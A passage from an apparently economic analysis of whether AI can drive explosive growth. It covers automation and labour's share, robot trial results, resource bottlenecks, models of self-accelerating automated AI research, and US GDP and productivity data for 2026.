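The conclusion requires a strong assumption, either that some essential physical task can't be automated with any finite amount of computing power, or that total computing power stops growing. The first contradicts Restrepo's premise that a finite amount is enough for every task. Bara suggests that limits on energy or reaction time might justify it, but human bodies do all these tasks on about 100 watts, so they are physically possible. The second contradicts Restrepo's other premise, that computing power keeps growing. If both premises hold but physical work needs a very large amount of computing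 power, machines take over that work later, and labour's share still falls to zero.

Bara's own numerical example ends this way. Computing power grows by 22% a year, and machines can do all cognitive work after about 12 years and all physical work after 92. Labour's share falls from 100% to 50% and then to zero. The 92-year figure is unreliable because Bara appears to have entered the world's computing power per second as if it were the total for a year. The example also assumes a workforce of only half a million people. The table corrects these inputs one after another.

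| Inputs | Years until machines can do all physical work |
|---|---|
| Bara's example | 92 |
| Computing power converted to a yearly total | 6 |
| Also a world workforce of 3.5 billion | 50 |
| Also computing power that doubles every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips did | 12 |

None of these dates is a forecast. With the first two corrections, the world in 2025 already had about 450 times the computing power it would have needed to automate all cognitive work. People were still doing most of that work, so computing power can't have been the only obstacle.

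Bara's reply also doesn't support slow growth. It sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at 1, which protects wages but doesn't cap output. If people did all physical work forever and computing power grew by 22% a year, output in the example would still grow by about 10% a year. With an elasticity below 1, permanent physical bottlenecks would hold back output, as in the Jones and Tonetti model, and labour's share of income would rise towards 100%.

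### What robots can do now

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) presented Google DeepMind's most capable model for controlling robots. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. Google DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not publish the number of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line.

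If 96% is the success rate for a whole container and a robot fills one every two minutes, it gets about ten wrong in an eight-hour shift. That may be acceptable if one person can check the work of several robots, but it would be much worse if each mistake stopped the line.

Results on other tasks vary widely. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), compares the new model with its predecessor. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These gains in one generation support McCluskey's view that robots are improving fast. But a robot that fails nearly half the time with a dustpan is too unreliable for a hospital to leave alone overnight with a confused patient.

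Moving from a successful demonstration to everyday use can take decades. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after five vehicles finished DARPA's desert race. A similar delay after the Mercedes-Benz trial would last until the late 2040s. Factories could move faster, because dropping a bracket does far less harm than crashing a car. Caring for patients or small children is more like driving, since a rare mistake can kill someone.

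Building the robots would also take time. Suppose a billion people do physical work that robots could take over, and factories build humanoids as fast as the world now builds motor vehicles, roughly 90 million a year. Replacing all of these workers would take about 11 years, or about four if each robot worked three shifts a day. So even if McCluskey is right about what robots can do in 2030, people would still do much of the world's physical work for years afterwards.

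Automation may also be possible long before it is worth paying for. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for many tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

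### When machines take over part of a job

The number of radiologists and their pay have both risen since 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton advised against training them. Suppose a radiologist spends half the day reading scans and the other half performing procedures and advising other doctors. If AI reads the scans for free, each radiologist can serve twice as many patients, at half the cost per patient. Hospitals then need more radiologists if the number of patients more than doubles, and fewer if it rises by less.

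Automating part of a job can raise demand for the human part, but only if customers want enough of the cheaper product. In farming, demand for workers fell. Benjamin Jones notes in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that 80 to 90% of American workers were in agriculture in the 18th century, compared with less than 2% now. Food became much cheaper, but people can eat only so much of it.

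Across the whole economy, spending still shifts toward whatever machines do badly. Benjamin Jones points out that a pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Free corn would make the chips only about 2.5% cheaper, because most of the price pays for processing, transport and shops. Workers in these remaining steps benefit from being scarce, but their scarcity also increases the reward for automating the steps. If the wage for stocking shelves doubled, a shelf-stocking robot could cost twice as much and still be worth buying. So radiologists' rising pay does not guarantee that people will keep the parts of the job that haven't been automated.

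### What full automation would leave in place

If machines could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as people, some limits on output would disappear, but others would remain.

| What limits output | Examples | Would full automation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can't do the work well or cheaply enough | Rewiring old buildings, much of nursing | Yes, by definition |
| Customers want a person, or the law requires one | Professional sports, jury service, some childcare | Only if preferences or laws change |
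| Inputs other than labour are scarce | Energy, land, minerals, time | No, but machines could increase the supply or use less |

Restrepo doubts that the preference for people will be very strong. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI could match the world's best, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. His argument is persuasive for treatments that people buy for their results. Thompson and colleagues reply that in sports, audiences pay for human struggle and achievement. They add that output can grow without limit if machines can do a group of tasks whose expansion alone keeps it growing, even if they can't do everything.

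Even so, a strong preference for services provided by people could slow measured growth. Suppose productivity rises by 0.5% a year in these services and by 30% in everything else. If people spend 30% of their income on these services, average productivity growth is about 21%. If they spend 90%, it is about 3.5%, even though productivity in everything else still rises by 30%. McCluskey could therefore be right about how fast machines will improve and still overestimate GDP growth.

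Legal requirements may leave less work for people than they seem to. If the law only requires a doctor's signature, one doctor could sign hundreds of AI-written reports a day. A rule that sets a minimum number of adults per child in a kindergarten limits output much more. Governments can change either rule, and they will face more pressure to do so as human work becomes more expensive relative to machines.

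Energy, land and minerals would remain scarce whether people or machines did the work. McCluskey expects energy to be among the main limits on growth after 2030. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), makes the stronger claim that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. Output would reach that level in about 115 years at 3% annual growth, but in 13 years at 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, think output could grow about a hundredfold before land and energy run short. Both claims can be true if the economy can switch resources, for example from gas to solar power.

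How easily the economy can switch away from natural resources again depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose resources account for 5% of costs, their supply stays fixed and everything else becomes unlimited. Under the infinite-productivity formula, output can then rise at most 2.1-fold if the elasticity between resources and everything else is 0.2, 3.6-fold if it is 0.3, and 20-fold if it is 0.5. At 30% annual growth, the economy would reach the 3.6-fold limit in five years. Doubling the supply of resources, or using them twice as efficiently, would double the limit. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, but it would have to do so very quickly to sustain 30% growth.

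Some processes, such as growing wheat and running clinical trials, also take time whether people or machines do the work. Machines can run many trials at once, so these delays limit how quickly growth can accelerate more than they limit how rich the economy can eventually become.

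## Whether automated AI research can speed up by itself

The speed of the Jones and Tonetti flywheel is limited by how much research the economy can pay for. A shorter loop may be possible inside an AI company. AI systems would find more efficient algorithms, the company would run the improved systems on chips it already owns, and those systems would look for the next improvement. Better chips require factories that take years to build, but the company can use better software in its research almost at once. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call such a loop a "software-driven intelligence explosion" if it compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

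Parts of the feedback loop already exist. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In March 2026 they did 1% of the company's research and development work with only general oversight from people, and by August they did 26%. These shares don't measure how much faster the research goes.

### The condition for progress that sustains itself

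The usual model applies the idea production function to AI software. Let A be software efficiency, or how many AI researchers a company can run on a given stock of chips. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth of A slows down as ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how AI researchers change this. Their number equals computing power multiplied by A, so each improvement in A also enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one. With computing power fixed, the equation becomes:

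dA/dt = constant · A^λ · A^φ

The first A is the growing workforce, and the second is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. The growth rate of A rises over time if λ + φ is above 1, or equivalently if r = λ/(1−φ) is above 1. Chan and colleagues call r the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the workforce available for the next round, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the workforce less than doubles, and progress fades.

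For the US economy as a whole, r is about 1/3, and estimates for software are higher. The table uses central estimates collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

| Field | r | Improvement when research effort doubles |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.33 | 1.3-fold |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.8-fold |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 2.4-fold |
| Language models | 1.89 | 3.7-fold |

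Researchers estimate r from historical data. The conventional test, according to Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is whether algorithm quality has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. The estimates are imprecise. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09 for vision and 1.07 to 3.21 for language. They counted only people who had published in the field, which misses anyone who contributed from a neighbouring field.

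A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some algorithms help much more at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small gains when it uses little. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to research may therefore have needed bigger computers, in which case r would be lower if the stock of chips stopped growing. Chan and colleagues also say r could be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and treat better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them, although even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

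### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate what an r above 1 would mean if AI did all AI research. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates across three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a 1−φ of 1.01. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. At these values, each doubling would take only 76% as long as the one before. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

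The calculation assumes that r stays at this level, that neither computing power nor data becomes a bottleneck, and that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency. It also assumes that AI research is fully automated at the start. Chan and colleagues don't say when that would happen, but they extrapolate from recent trends that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

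The λ of 1.40 is unusually high. Most models set λ at 1 or below to allow for duplicated work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, so the result depends only moderately on λ, provided that r is about 1.4. At an r of 0.83, the estimate for chess, progress would slow down.

In another respect the calculation may be too cautious. It starts from today's pace, but full automation would suddenly increase the number of researchers. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten.

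The time each round of improvement takes may be a harder limit. When progress is ten times as fast, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model without training a new one, and more efficient training shortens the runs, but nobody knows how far either method can go. Ord proves that AI capability can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. If every round took at least three months, there could be at most four a year, however much each one improved AI. Growth could still accelerate for a long time under this limit. The equation can't hold for long, though, since with Chan and colleagues' numbers it makes A infinite two months after the tenfold speed-up.

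### When software, chips and the economy improve together

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can keep going with help from other loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which run more AI researchers.

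Suppose 1% better software speeds up software discoveries by 0.7% and chip discoveries by 0.4%, while 1% better chips speed up chip discoveries by 0.7% and software discoveries by 0.4%. If chips stop improving, software growth fades, because 0.7% is less than the 1% needed to maintain the growth rate. If software and chips both improve by 1%, discoveries speed up by 1.1% in both sectors, and growth accelerates. With many sectors, these effects form a matrix, and growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

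Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume that software research is fully automated, along with 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output at a finite date, within six years. This is a much stronger outcome than a tenfold speed-up of AI research.

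The wider loop is slower than the software loop because it needs hardware and money, but it can begin before GDP changes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the "output" in such a model can be one company's revenue. A company with a better model earns more and buys more chips, even if the wider economy hardly changes. At present, investors rather than customers provide most of what AI laboratories spend, so the loop depends on investors' expectations. It can also meet physical and political limits. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

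Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept this in principle but note that no data exist on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how strongly those tasks would hold back the rest.

### Research steps that resist automation

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks three questions about any field of research: what share of the tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed (Jones, 2026), he argues that people who expect a radical acceleration tend to overlook the bottlenecks.

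Research tools have removed single bottlenecks before. Statistical software runs a regression on a million observations in seconds, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Data analysis is much of what economists do, yet Jones sees no sign that economic knowledge has advanced ten times as fast since. Economists still need a good question, suitable data and a way to tell cause from coincidence. Jones makes a similar point about AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It solved a problem that people had found very hard, but designing a drug takes many further steps, most of them experiments.

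Jones cites his work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor as evidence that tasks in science and invention combine like a harmonic mean, a σ of 0.5. Infinite productivity in half the tasks then only doubles the rate of progress. By the same formula, a tenfold speed-up requires infinite productivity in 90% of research tasks if the researchers AI replaces stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks, about 68% is enough.

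AI's mistakes can create bottlenecks too. As in Kremer's O-ring model, errors in 2% of the work can ruin a whole project. Jones therefore expects people to keep checking the key parts of research as long as language models make errors that are hard to spot.

AI research could be less prone to these bottlenecks than medicine or economics. Most of its experiments are computer programs, and a faster or more accurate model is easy to recognise. But the experiments still need computing power, which AI companies can't copy the way they copy software.

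### Whether experiments need scarce computing power

If computing power is essential to AI research, many automated researchers will mostly be waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, test this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power by comparing the computing power each company used per employee with the cost of employees relative to computing power.

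Two versions of the model give opposite answers. In one, computing power is useful in any form. It became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies' use of it per employee rose more than proportionally. A 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with about 26% more computing power per employee, so the elasticity is 2.58 and researchers can easily make up for a lack of chips.

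In the other version, only experiments close in size to the company's largest models count. As those models grew, each such experiment needed more computing power, so its price rose faster than wages even though computing itself got cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

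| What research needs besides researchers | Estimated elasticity | Condition for a software-only explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | r above 1 |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 (in effect zero) | φ above 1 |

A φ above 1 would mean ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. Progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem in this version, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion.

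Neither estimate is strong evidence. The four companies together provide only 27 yearly observations, and their headcounts include sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training, so the number of near-frontier experiments could never change in their data. They acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The one-third figure is also doubtful. It implies that research used a quarter of the combined total, but according to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

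Even if computing power is essential, automation could speed up research before a shortage of chips limits it. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model, according to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. By the infinite-productivity formula, an unlimited supply of free researchers would then raise effective research effort by 11% if the elasticity is 0.2, raise it by 50% if the elasticity is 0.5, and multiply it by about five if the elasticity is 0.8. So an elasticity below 1 rules out a software-only explosion under ordinary assumptions about ideas, but the gain from automation could still be anywhere from tiny to large.

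Whether automated AI research can speed up by itself also depends heavily on how well small experiments predict full-size results. If AI researchers could learn as much from experiments a tenth as large, the same chips could run ten times as many. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant. Chan and colleagues think it could plausibly improve, since AI companies already extrapolate from very small models, but they think the available data can't settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to its research teams. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

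### Are today's loops strong enough?

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues look for one that people can check earlier, while humans still do part of the work. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

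Their condition is that the product of three effects exceeds 1. The first is how much research effort improves algorithms. They set this effect at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5, or about 4.5 index points per doubling of efficiency. The third is how much each additional index point raises research productivity. To meet the condition, each point must raise it by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

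Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that in recent years each point of model improvement has raised productivity by 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported in an internal survey that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would give only 2 to 4% per point.

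The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year, not threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Their conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself may be correct, but it depends on which published estimate of algorithmic progress you use. They also expect the gain per point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

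Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that a single index combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. A software explosion needs fast progress in both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow overall progress, as in Baumol's cost disease. When capability improves alone, a company has to spread a fixed supply of computing power over more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

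Tadepalli measures progress in AI capability with METR's estimate of the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Long tasks are rarer than short ones, and given the estimated distribution of task lengths, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this progress to software and the rest to more computing power. At these rates, software progress alone would reduce the share of AI research that only people can do by more than two thirds a year. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for US private business is 1.7% a year.

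An explosion requires both kinds of progress to score above 1. Capability scores 3.45 and efficiency scores 1.07. When Tadepalli varies the inputs over the range of published evidence, both scores exceed 1 in 49% of cases. The ranges reflect how far the sources disagree rather than how likely each value is, so this is not a 49% probability of an explosion. The main finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower score in 80% of cases. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

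The elasticity of substitution is important elsewhere in this debate but accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty here. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61, but capability would still score about 1.7 if the elasticity were 0.2. In this model, strong bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion as long as machines keep taking over the bottleneck tasks this quickly. Benjamin Jones's harmonic mean leads to a more pessimistic result because it holds the set of automated tasks fixed.

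Tadepalli's optimistic score for capability is based on software and research tasks with clear measures of success, which may be the easiest to automate. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question. These studies don't independently confirm one another, because Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the study by Cunningham and colleagues, and Davidson and Korinek co-wrote both the network model and the paper by Chan and colleagues.

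### Where research waits now

AI may move the bottleneck in research from thinking to testing. Benjamin Jones gives the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that suggested about ten times as many stable materials as were already known. Choosing a direction is often only the start of a project, and he thinks experiments could hold back the rest. If a laboratory has three times as many ideas but tests only twice as many, it will still fall behind, and further improvements in generating ideas would add little.

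One way to deal with a backlog is to choose better which ideas to test. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI is already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will succeed. But they also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who found weaknesses in both judgment and execution when AI systems attempted research on their own.

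Anthropic's own results are more favorable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time at making AI research decisions, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing the next step in a running project may be easier than planning a whole project, because the results so far provide guidance.

Testing is much less of an obstacle in mathematics, where a computer can often check the result. Chan and colleagues note that AI models have recently improved at mathematics and coding by attempting problems and learning from which attempts worked. When machines can check results as well as produce them, many AI researchers can work without waiting for anyone to check their results, though someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving. In biology, progress may depend more on slow and expensive experiments.

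Results in AI research are harder to check than those in mathematics but easier to check than those in medicine. A computer can quickly check whether new code runs faster, but testing whether a new model design works at full size may take months and a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of research that are easy to check until the other parts limit further progress.

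### From faster AI to faster growth

None of these conditions for self-sustaining AI progress requires GDP to grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow kind. The loop could lead to solutions to old mathematical problems and new materials from computational chemistry, while progress stays slow in work that is harder to check or depends on scarce data.

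A narrow acceleration could still spread. An AI built to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help robots and other systems whose data are expensive to collect. Benjamin Jones also sees reason for optimism in services such as medical diagnosis, insurance and legal work. They make up a large part of modern economies and their productivity has been hard to improve, but much of their work is cognitive.

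Every such gain depends on tasks outside the laboratory. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, factories would have to make it and nurses would have to give it to people one by one. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

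In Korinek and Suh's model, growth equals the automation rate divided by 1−σ. If σ is 0.3 and people's share of tasks shrinks by 1.7% a year, growth is 2.4%. Suppose AI research then becomes ten times as fast. If the rest of the economy also automated ten times as fast and investment kept up, growth would rise to 24%. If hospitals, builders and schools could raise the automation rate only to 4%, growth would be 5.7%, however fast AI research became.

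## What the economy shows so far

The rival views differ more about future growth than about past growth. On the slow path of Jones and Tonetti (version of 29 March 2026), income per person would now be only about 0.1% above its old trend. On their fast path, it would have been growing by more than 5% a year since 2025. The AI insiders who forecast growth of 10% or more mostly expect it later, so ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't contradict them. Of the three, only the fast path can really be tested against growth so far, and the official figures count against it.

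### Growth and productivity in 2026

US growth was high in the latest quarter reported. In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September, up from 2.2% in the quarter before. The economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months, which would add up to 4.3% over four such quarters. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of only 0.2% at the end of 2025. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites a running estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

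Productivity figures also jump from quarter to quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its revised *Productivity and Costs* (2026) on 8 December. Labour productivity here is output per hour worked, so, unlike TFP, it also rises when workers get more equipment.

| US series | Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | Change over the year | Average per year since late 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
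| Output, nonfarm business | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Labour productivity, nonfarm business | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Labour productivity, manufacturing | −0.5% | −0.1% | 0.3% |

Output rose by 2.6% over the year, the same as in 2025 and about half of what the fast path would require. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, clearly faster than the 1.5% of the previous twelve years, but only about as fast as the 2.2% average since 1947.

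AI probably explains little of the improvement in productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), four Federal Reserve economists conclude that growth picked up mostly before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on the total has been small so far. They completed most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. A Stanford expert is more optimistic and thinks the gains started to arrive in 2025, as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

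One quarter of data can't settle this. BLS first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, then raised the estimate to 4.9% about a month later. That 1.3-point revision is larger than the 0.7 points that Aghion and Bunel expected AI to add in a year.

We could detect explosive growth in GDP fairly quickly, but we couldn't distinguish the slow path from no acceleration within anyone's working life. Suppose annual growth normally differs from its average by about two percentage points, and we want the measured average to differ from 2% by twice its standard error. If true growth were 10%, one year of data would be enough. At the fast path's initial 4.2%, we would need three or four years. At 2.5%, which the slow path reaches only in 2075, we would need 64 years.

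### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies can spend on data centres, which adds to demand whether or not the AI turns out to be useful, or people can use AI to produce more with the same effort. In the growth models, automation means only the second, but much of the recent news is about the spending. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the initial estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%.

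Even building data centres has added less to GDP than these figures suggest. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates the effect with FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports. If a company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, and GDP doesn't change because imports are subtracted. The part produced at home is about 0.3% of GDP, which is also Furman's estimate of the overall effect. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, raises the estimate to 0.6%.

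Spread over the roughly two years since the building boom began, 0.6% is less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. This boost would also be temporary, because construction adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. If spending stayed at 1.6% of GDP, the level Furman expects by the end of 2026, its effect would level off at about 0.45% of GDP by the end of 2028. If the building boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

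The boom has also displaced other investment. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, partly because extra demand pushes up interest rates in an economy already near full employment. This matters for the flywheel because the economy has so far added some of its new computing power by building fewer factories, offices and warehouses.

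Furman's simulation leaves out any gain from using AI. He does see a small rise in productivity beginning, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### What faster coding has produced

Programming is the best place to look for such gains, because AI has automated more of it than of almost any other work. If other steps are weak links, better coding tools should raise the output of finished software much less than the output of code. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, gives the example of a developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for code reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with teammates.

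*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper from May 2026, measures the effect of AI tools on the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted the tools with similar developers, before and after adoption. It measures coding activity by the number of commits, which are saved changes to a project. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

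This is the pattern that weak links would produce, though it doesn't tell us how weak they are. We can apply the constant-elasticity formula to a project in which coding output rises 2.8-fold, everything else stays the same, and releases rise by 30%. Many combinations of σ and coding's share of costs fit these numbers:

| σ between coding and other steps | Coding's share of costs that fits | Rise in releases if commits doubled again | Rise in releases if coding became infinitely productive |
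|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 34% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| 1 | 25% | 55% | No limit |

The last row has no weak links in the strict sense. Releases rise slowly there only because coding is a quarter of the work. The next generation of tools will be more informative. If commits double again and releases hardly move, σ is low. If releases rise to 50% above their pre-AI level, the bottleneck is much softer than Jones and Tonetti assume. Commits are an imperfect measure because an AI agent may save its work more often than a person would.

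The effect on the whole economy is small either way. Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026) study the size of this software engineering channel in *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*. By the same formula, if software makes up 2% of costs, 30% more of it raises GDP by roughly 0.4% at a σ of 0.3 and 0.5% at a σ of 0.5, provided every software maker gains as much as these developers did. Spread over three years, that would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, far too little to see in the quarterly figures. This estimate leaves out anything the new software helped other industries to automate.

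### Few firms use AI heavily

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The two surveys must cover different kinds of company, because the share reporting an effect on profit in one is higher than the share using AI at all in the other. Carollo and colleagues find that use is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

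Light use alone can explain why AI's effect on productivity is hard to find. The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues wrote for Anthropic imply that AI did about 1.4% of human tasks in mid-2026. If AI makes that work 35% more productive, as in their modest scenario, it saves about a quarter of the labour those tasks need. Since labour receives roughly two thirds of income, the total gain so far would be about 0.25% of output. A much larger effect would be surprising at this stage under any theory, including one that predicts explosive growth.

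McKinsey's unchanged 37% is slightly harder to reconcile with the view that the gains have begun to arrive. If companies were learning to profit from AI, the share should be rising. But gains could be growing even while the share stays flat, because a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 10% would count the same in both years.

### Why the gains might come late

Electric power is the usual precedent for a long delay. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric one saved little. The larger gains came only after factories rearranged production around small motors. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee that draws on a 1990 paper by the historian Paul David, dates this change to after 1914–17, more than thirty years after Edison's station opened.

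Reorganising can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year, and five of them spend a year redesigning how the firm works with AI. Sales fall to $9.5 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The firm has invested in a better way of working, but the accounts don't record that as output. If sales then rise to $11 million with the same hours, measured productivity rises by 16%. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson.

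Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that demand from AI has been raising prices for two years and that the increases are now reaching consumer electronics.

Because of the delay, slow growth in 2026 is compatible with both sides of the dispute. If firms are still reorganising, growth will pick up when they finish, but if human tasks are weak links, growth will stay slow until machines take over most of them. The two explanations overlap, since people do most of the reorganising.

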